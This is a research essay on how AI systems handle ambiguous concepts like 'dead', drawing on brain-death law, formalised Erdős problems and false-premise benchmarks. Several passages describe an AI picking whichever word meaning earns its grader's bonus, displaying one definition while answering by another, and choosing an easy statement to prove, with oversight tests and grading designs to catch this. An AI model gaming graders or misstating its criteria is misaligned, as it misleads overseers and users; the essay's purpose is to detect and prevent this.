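People usually have a reason for asking a question, and it often shows which meaning they intend. A surgeon who asks whether Ruth is dead may want to know whether her liver can legally be removed. Her brother, who is abroad, may want to know whether he can still see her before her heart stops. A short answer in the sense each of them needs seems more helpful than a lecture on the criteria for death.

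The Harvard committee stated its purposes in choosing a new criterion for death. Patients in permanent coma were a burden on their families and occupied hospital beds, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs. The committee advised doctors to declare death before switching off the respirator, because otherwise they would be switching it off while the patient was still legally alive.

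In 1970, Kansas passed the first law to recognise brain death, and the text mentioned transplants. Capron and Kass objected that this suggested one standard of death for organ donors and another for everyone else. An AI system that adapts the meaning of "dead" to each asker would create the same problem on a larger scale, and people other than the asker would read its answers. If it writes "dead" in Ruth's record for a doctor deciding whether to stop treatment, a transplant team may later read the entry in another sense.

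In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick call the merging of separate audiences into one "context collapse". This is a danger in hospital records, for example. An answer that depends on the asker's purpose should at least indicate that purpose, as in "dead under state law".

The worst risk is that the system will choose the meaning that gives the answer its grader hopes for. Suppose a grader gives one point for any answer that is true on some reasonable reading, plus an unintended bonus of 0.01 for welcome news. If the patient is awake, "alive" earns a point and "dead" earns at most 0.01, so the bonus hardly matters. For Ruth, both answers earn the point, so even a bonus this small decides between them. A fact-checker wouldn't notice the bias, because every answer would be true on some reasonable reading.

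Lucy Smith's case suggests a way to detect this. Suppose one heir inherits if she outlived her husband and another inherits if they died together. Both heirs ask the system who died first, for the same purpose but with opposite hopes. If it judges death by breathing for the first heir and by consciousness for the second, it is fitting the meaning of "died" to their wishes rather than their purpose. An overseer can run the same test on any system by keeping the stated purpose fixed and reversing what the asker seems to want. Some change in tone is fine, but the system should use the word in the same sense.

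### Ask back, and repair the concept

A system that doesn't know the purpose of a question can ask. This takes time, which may matter a great deal in an operating theatre, though perhaps not in a hospital corridor. The larger problem is that Ruth's sister has probably never separated heartbeat from brain function, so if the system asks "Which do you mean?", she has to choose a meaning on the spot. The Harvard committee thought it "unsound and undesirable" to force the family to decide when to declare death. The wording can also push her towards an answer. For example, "Do you mean whether her heart is beating, or whether she is really gone?" strongly implies that the second is what matters.

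The philosophers of language Sterken and Kirkpatrick explain that when people understand each other, they rely on a common ground, the information they take each other to share, and each remark addresses some question the conversation is about. If people are discussing where to eat, "My knee is hurting" is a request to eat nearby.

Common ground can fail without anyone noticing. In one of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's examples, John thinks Jones murdered Smith and Mary thinks Brown did. When they discuss "the murderer of Smith", John revises his beliefs about Jones and Mary revises hers about Brown. A doctor and a sister discussing whether Ruth is "still alive" could misunderstand each other in the same way for some time, until one of them mentions the funeral or the physiotherapy. Sterken and Kirkpatrick suspect that the design of current language models limits how well they can keep track of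 common ground, in part because instructions fixed before a conversation are a poor substitute for a context that both sides build together.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives a more practical account of repair. In its example, someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI adds bright colours and cartoons. Both understand the words, and either poster would fit them. Telling the AI to make the poster "less childish" might fix the cartoons but not the crowded text.

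They describe each side's understanding as a frame, made up of the features it treats as relevant, the values it prefers for them, how the features depend on each other, and which matter most. A repair can change the information the other side works from ("People will see this from across a school hallway"), the way it thinks ("Imagine a five-year-old walking past"), or the frame directly ("Use less text"). The repair is finished when the remaining differences don't affect the task.

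In Ruth's case, this suggests better questions than "Which do you mean?" A doctor could ask Ruth's sister what she expects to see if the ventilator stays on for another month. If she expects Ruth to open her eyes, she is mistaken about the facts. If she expects no change but says that a warm body with a beating heart is a living person, she is using the heart criterion, and no further test result will change her mind.

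The framework came from reading, discussion and worked examples, so we don't yet know how well it works with real users. Subramonyam and colleagues also don't assume that the frame an AI displays matches what happens inside it. A system could display an agreeable definition of "dead" and then answer by a different one, which is the human simulator problem applied to definitions. To catch this, an overseer should apply the displayed definition to new patients and check whether the system's verdicts match.

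### Ask about consequences instead

We could avoid the word "dead" and ask whether Ruth will wake up, whether she would breathe if we switched off the ventilator, and how long her body could keep going if we left it on. The answers don't depend on what "dead" means. Christiano and colleagues recommend similar questions, about causes, for borderline chairs and strawberries.

They can also reveal mistakes that the old word hides. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, explains that the 1980 act rested on the mistaken belief that the brain holds the body's functions together, so that the body soon fails without it. Some bodies have survived for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Anyone who had kept asking how long the body could last would have found the error, which would not have shown up in a file of correct "dead" verdicts.

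But the new questions can also be ambiguous in ways that are easy to miss. "Has her circulation stopped for good?" could mean that nobody can restart it or that nobody will. The 2023 draft uses "irreversible" for the first meaning and "permanent" for the second. Whether the stop is permanent depends on what doctors intend to do, as well as on her body. If they decide that she is dead and so don't try to restart her heart, they make it true that her heart has permanently stopped.

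NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) describes a procedure in which surgeons use a pump to restart blood flow through a donor's organs, minutes after the donor's circulation has stopped and doctors have declared death. The surgeons clamp the vessels that supply the head to make sure the donor is also brain-dead. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that restarting the circulation reverses the condition that justified declaring death, so surgeons take organs from people who are "no longer dead". The federal official who oversees the transplant system considers the procedure ethical. Ross and the official could agree on every measurement of blood flow and still disagree about whether the procedure is ethical.

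For the same reason, an overseer should avoid asking "Will her heart be beating next week?" That depends on whether the doctors switch off the ventilator, and their decision may depend on the AI's answer. "If we leave the ventilator on, will her heart be beating next week?" doesn't have this problem.

Finally, someone may need an answer that uses the old word because a law or contract uses it. Courts divide an estate based on whether its owner is dead, not on hormone levels. In June 2026 the parents of a two-year-old in Texas sued to stop a hospital from even testing for brain death. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain death testing*, explains that once doctors there declare a patient brain-dead, the hospital can withdraw life support. Replacing "Is she dead?" with questions about reflexes would not have helped these parents, because under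 the law the answers would still determine whether she was declared dead. Replacing the question also leaves whoever reads the answers to decide whether they amount to "dead", and that person can choose the convenient meaning as easily as a machine can.

### Fix the meaning beforehand

The model act instead fixes a meaning before anyone knows which patients it will apply to. That makes it harder to choose a criterion to suit a particular case.

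Capron and Kass had distinguished four levels at which death could be defined: the basic idea of death, general bodily standards, working criteria, and particular tests. The act sets the standards and leaves the tests to doctors, so that new machines would not make it out of date. The presidential commission avoided the basic idea because it feared that philosophical disputes would lose the act its support.

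This worked in most cases for decades. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected at the time that a standard of death must be adequate in every case, not just the overwhelming majority. They proposed that death is always the death of the brain, and that a stopped heart is evidence of it. Their version would have explained how the two halves of the act fit together, but it would not have settled Ruth's case, because it too required the loss of all brain functions.

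Someone also has to persuade people to accept the fixed meaning. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes how New Jersey lets people with religious objections opt out of the brain criterion for death, so a patient could be dead on one side of the state border and alive on the other. Both descriptions can be true if "dead" in each place means "dead under this state's law". An AI system that answered "dead" would therefore also need to name the state for its answer to be complete.

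### What a formal statement fixes

Mathematicians can fix meanings much more precisely. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program checks every step, and the formal statement determines exactly what an accepted proof proves. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems produced such proofs for many open problems, including some that Paul Erdős posed.

*The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets of the equations K/n=1/x+1/y+1/z* (2026) shows how this helps a reader. For K = 4 and n = 5, the equation has the solution 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20, and the paper is about how many values of n have no solution. Its Lean proof runs to 25,504 lines, but a separate file restates the main results in 122. Someone who trusts the checker needs to read only those 122 lines and the definitions they use to learn what the paper proved. The paper also lists the places where the formal statements differ from the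 English, none of which changes a conclusion.

People can rely on a theorem without correctly understanding its proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how ChatGPT drafted an argument with a gap, and the automated prover Aristotle turned that argument into a complete Lean proof. The mathematicians noticed the gap only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had repaired it.

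However, a checker can't verify that the statement is the one people meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of open problems in Lean, sorts the mismatches into three levels. Someone may translate a clear statement wrongly. The original statement may leave out details that a specialist would supply. Or its wording may not express what its author intended, which is the hardest kind of mismatch for a Lean expert to fix without knowing the subject.

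For example, Erdős problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any (k − 2)th power larger than 1. If f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8, then k is 5 and the relevant powers are cubes. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so every value of f is too. Since 8 is a cube, the answer is "no" for a reason that has nothing to do with what Erdős wanted to know. Several attempts to formalise the problem showed that it needed extra conditions, including one that excludes polynomials like this. The English version now includes those conditions.

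Erdős problem 124 went further wrong, because a machine, Aristotle, solved the unintended version in late 2025. The problem asks whether sums of distinct powers of certain bases include every large enough whole number. The formal statement allowed 1 to count as a power of each base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, we can then make 5 by adding 3 and 1 from base 3 to another 1 from base 4. A harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős co-wrote, leaves out the 1s, so no sum equals 5. Aristotle's proof of the easier version was correct, but it did not answer the harder one.

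*LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions a Google DeepMind survey in which only 13 of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". It adds that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A Lean proof rules out bad reasoning, but a valid proof that answers a question nobody meant to ask would still not be meaningful.

So people have to check the statements by hand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems, relied on one author to choose the most faithful version whenever the public collection had several. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the test accepts only proofs and disproofs, so the question became three conjectures, one for each number. This split follows the logician's picture of a question as a choice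 among direct answers, which is safe here because a theorem guarantees that one of them is true.

We can use the same procedure for a question like the one about Ruth, but we can't expect the same certainty. A mathematical definition ultimately relies on terms that everyone uses in the same way, while the act's definition relies on "functions" and "irreversible", which turned out to be as unsettled as "dead". Whoever writes the statement also has a lot of influence over the result. If the system that looks for a proof also chooses what to prove, it can choose the easy version, so a different person or system should write the statement before the search begins.

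### Does it matter which candidate we choose?

All six policies take effort, and using them on every question would be wasteful. An overseer could ignore an indeterminacy unless the best action depends on which candidate fixes the word's meaning. Let V(a, i) be how good action a would be if candidate i fixed the meaning. The indeterminacy is harmless for a decision if some action a has the highest V(a, i) for every i.

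Subramonyam and colleagues use a similar standard. They call a shared understanding sufficient if the remaining differences don't affect the joint task. The philosopher Richard Roelofs applied the idea to death in 1978. He left to philosophers the question of whether brain death is a kind of death, as a square is a kind of rectangle. In his view, doctors need to know only whether to treat it as death, and they can settle that first.

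The test also explains why the same uncertainty can matter at one time and not at another. In 1968 doctors had no accepted way to take a living patient in a coma off a ventilator, so they had to know whether someone like Ruth was dead. In 1976 the court in the Karen Ann Quinlan case ruled that a patient's representative could refuse further treatment. If Ruth's family agrees, her doctors may now stop the ventilator whether she is dead or alive, so the choice of criterion no longer affects that decision. It still affects whether surgeons may remove her liver before the ventilator is stopped, because transplant rules require a donor to be dead.

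As this example suggests, the meaning of a word often matters to a decision only because some rule contains the word. Someone who cares whether Ruth can feel pain should ask that. But AI systems also work under rules in ordinary language, such as "never harm a living person", and how an unsettled word in such a rule is interpreted can change what the system is allowed to do.

There are good reasons not to rely on the test alone. People reuse answers, so a "yes" that was harmless when the only decision was about the ventilator can do damage when someone copies it into a donor register or training data. The test also can't cover candidates that nobody has thought of. And some people want to know whether Ruth is dead even if they will do nothing about it, so that they know how to mourn or pray for her.

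Another difficulty is that if the system applies the test, it must guess what its overseer might decide. A wrong guess removes both the warning and the information needed to notice the error. A reasonable compromise is to always record the candidates and use the test only to decide how prominently the answer mentions them. The surgeon then gets a short answer, and the transplant team can later find out what it meant.

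### How language models handle false premises and ambiguity

These policies require noticing when a question assumes something false and when it has several meanings. Researchers have studied these two simpler abilities, but they have not tested the policies themselves on changing concepts.

Language models still have difficulty with the first of these. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions which found that the more strongly a question presupposed a claim, the more often models agreed with it, even when it was false. "Is it true that patients like Ruth recover?" is therefore safer than "How long until Ruth recovers?" In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) sorted false premises about images into thirteen types by the ability needed to spot them. They found that current models struggled to recognise them,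 although further training helped considerably.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general, so models should not simply challenge more questions. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions contain a false presupposition, and a checker catches 80 per cent of them but also objects to 10 per cent of the sound questions. It will make 40 justified corrections and 95 unjustified ones, so about 70 per cent of its corrections will be wrong. An overseer who reads them will soon learn to ignore them all, including any that point to a real ontology shift.

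*XYBench* deals with mistaken assumptions about method, which fact-checking would not reveal. Someone may ask how to do one thing because they wrongly think it will achieve another. A visitor who wants to find out whether Ruth could recover, for example, might ask how to take her pulse. The question contains no false statement about her pulse, but even a perfect answer would mislead the visitor.

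All of these tests are limited to flaws their makers already know about. A test-writer can put a false claim about a medicine into a question, but can't deliberately write a question that overlooks a distinction nobody has drawn yet. In 1900, a test-writer would have classed "Is the patient dead?" as a sound question, because doctors did not yet distinguish brain death from the permanent stopping of the heart.

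Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers a related situation, in which the model doesn't accept the framework of the question. It allows the model to answer within that framework if the context makes clear that the answer presumes it. For example, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers does not imply endorsing it. By this rule, a system could tell Ruth's family what follows for her if death requires the heart to stop, even if the system itself would use another criterion.

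The rule works when both sides can see that there is a framework. The chemist who asked about the phlogiston in a piece of coal could not see one, so a system would have to begin with a corrective answer.

OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, instructs a model facing ambiguity to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the disruption of asking a question. This is sensible advice, but a model can follow it only if it has noticed that more than one interpretation is possible.

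### Grading the answers

Graders can do more harm than askers because a system carries what graders reward into later conversations. The simplest improvement is to mark separately which meaning the system used and whether its answer is correct under that meaning. With a single mark for "correct", a system can use an unsuitable meaning and still get a good mark by giving an answer the grader likes.

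Whoever judges the choice of meaning should either not know which answer it produces or have no stake in that answer. The Harvard committee likewise advised that doctors involved in a later transplant should take no part in declaring the donor dead. For an AI system, one grader could see only the question, the asker's purpose and the proposed definition of "dead". A second could check the system's verdict against the definition and the medical facts. Neither could then reward the system for choosing a definition because it gives a hoped-for answer.

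This arrangement takes more work than giving a single mark, and the definition can reveal the answer. Anyone who reads "the heart has stopped" and knows that Ruth is on a ventilator can guess the verdict. The first grader should therefore judge definitions for a whole class of patients at once, as lawmakers do, and the system should have to use the approved definition for all of them.

Graders also need a way to reward a system for pointing out a meaning that nobody had considered. If any new meaning earns credit, the system will invent useless ones. A better rule gives credit only if the system can describe a case in which the new meaning changes the answer and explain why such a case might arise. In 1900, a system could have earned that credit by describing a machine that breathes for a patient whose brain has stopped.
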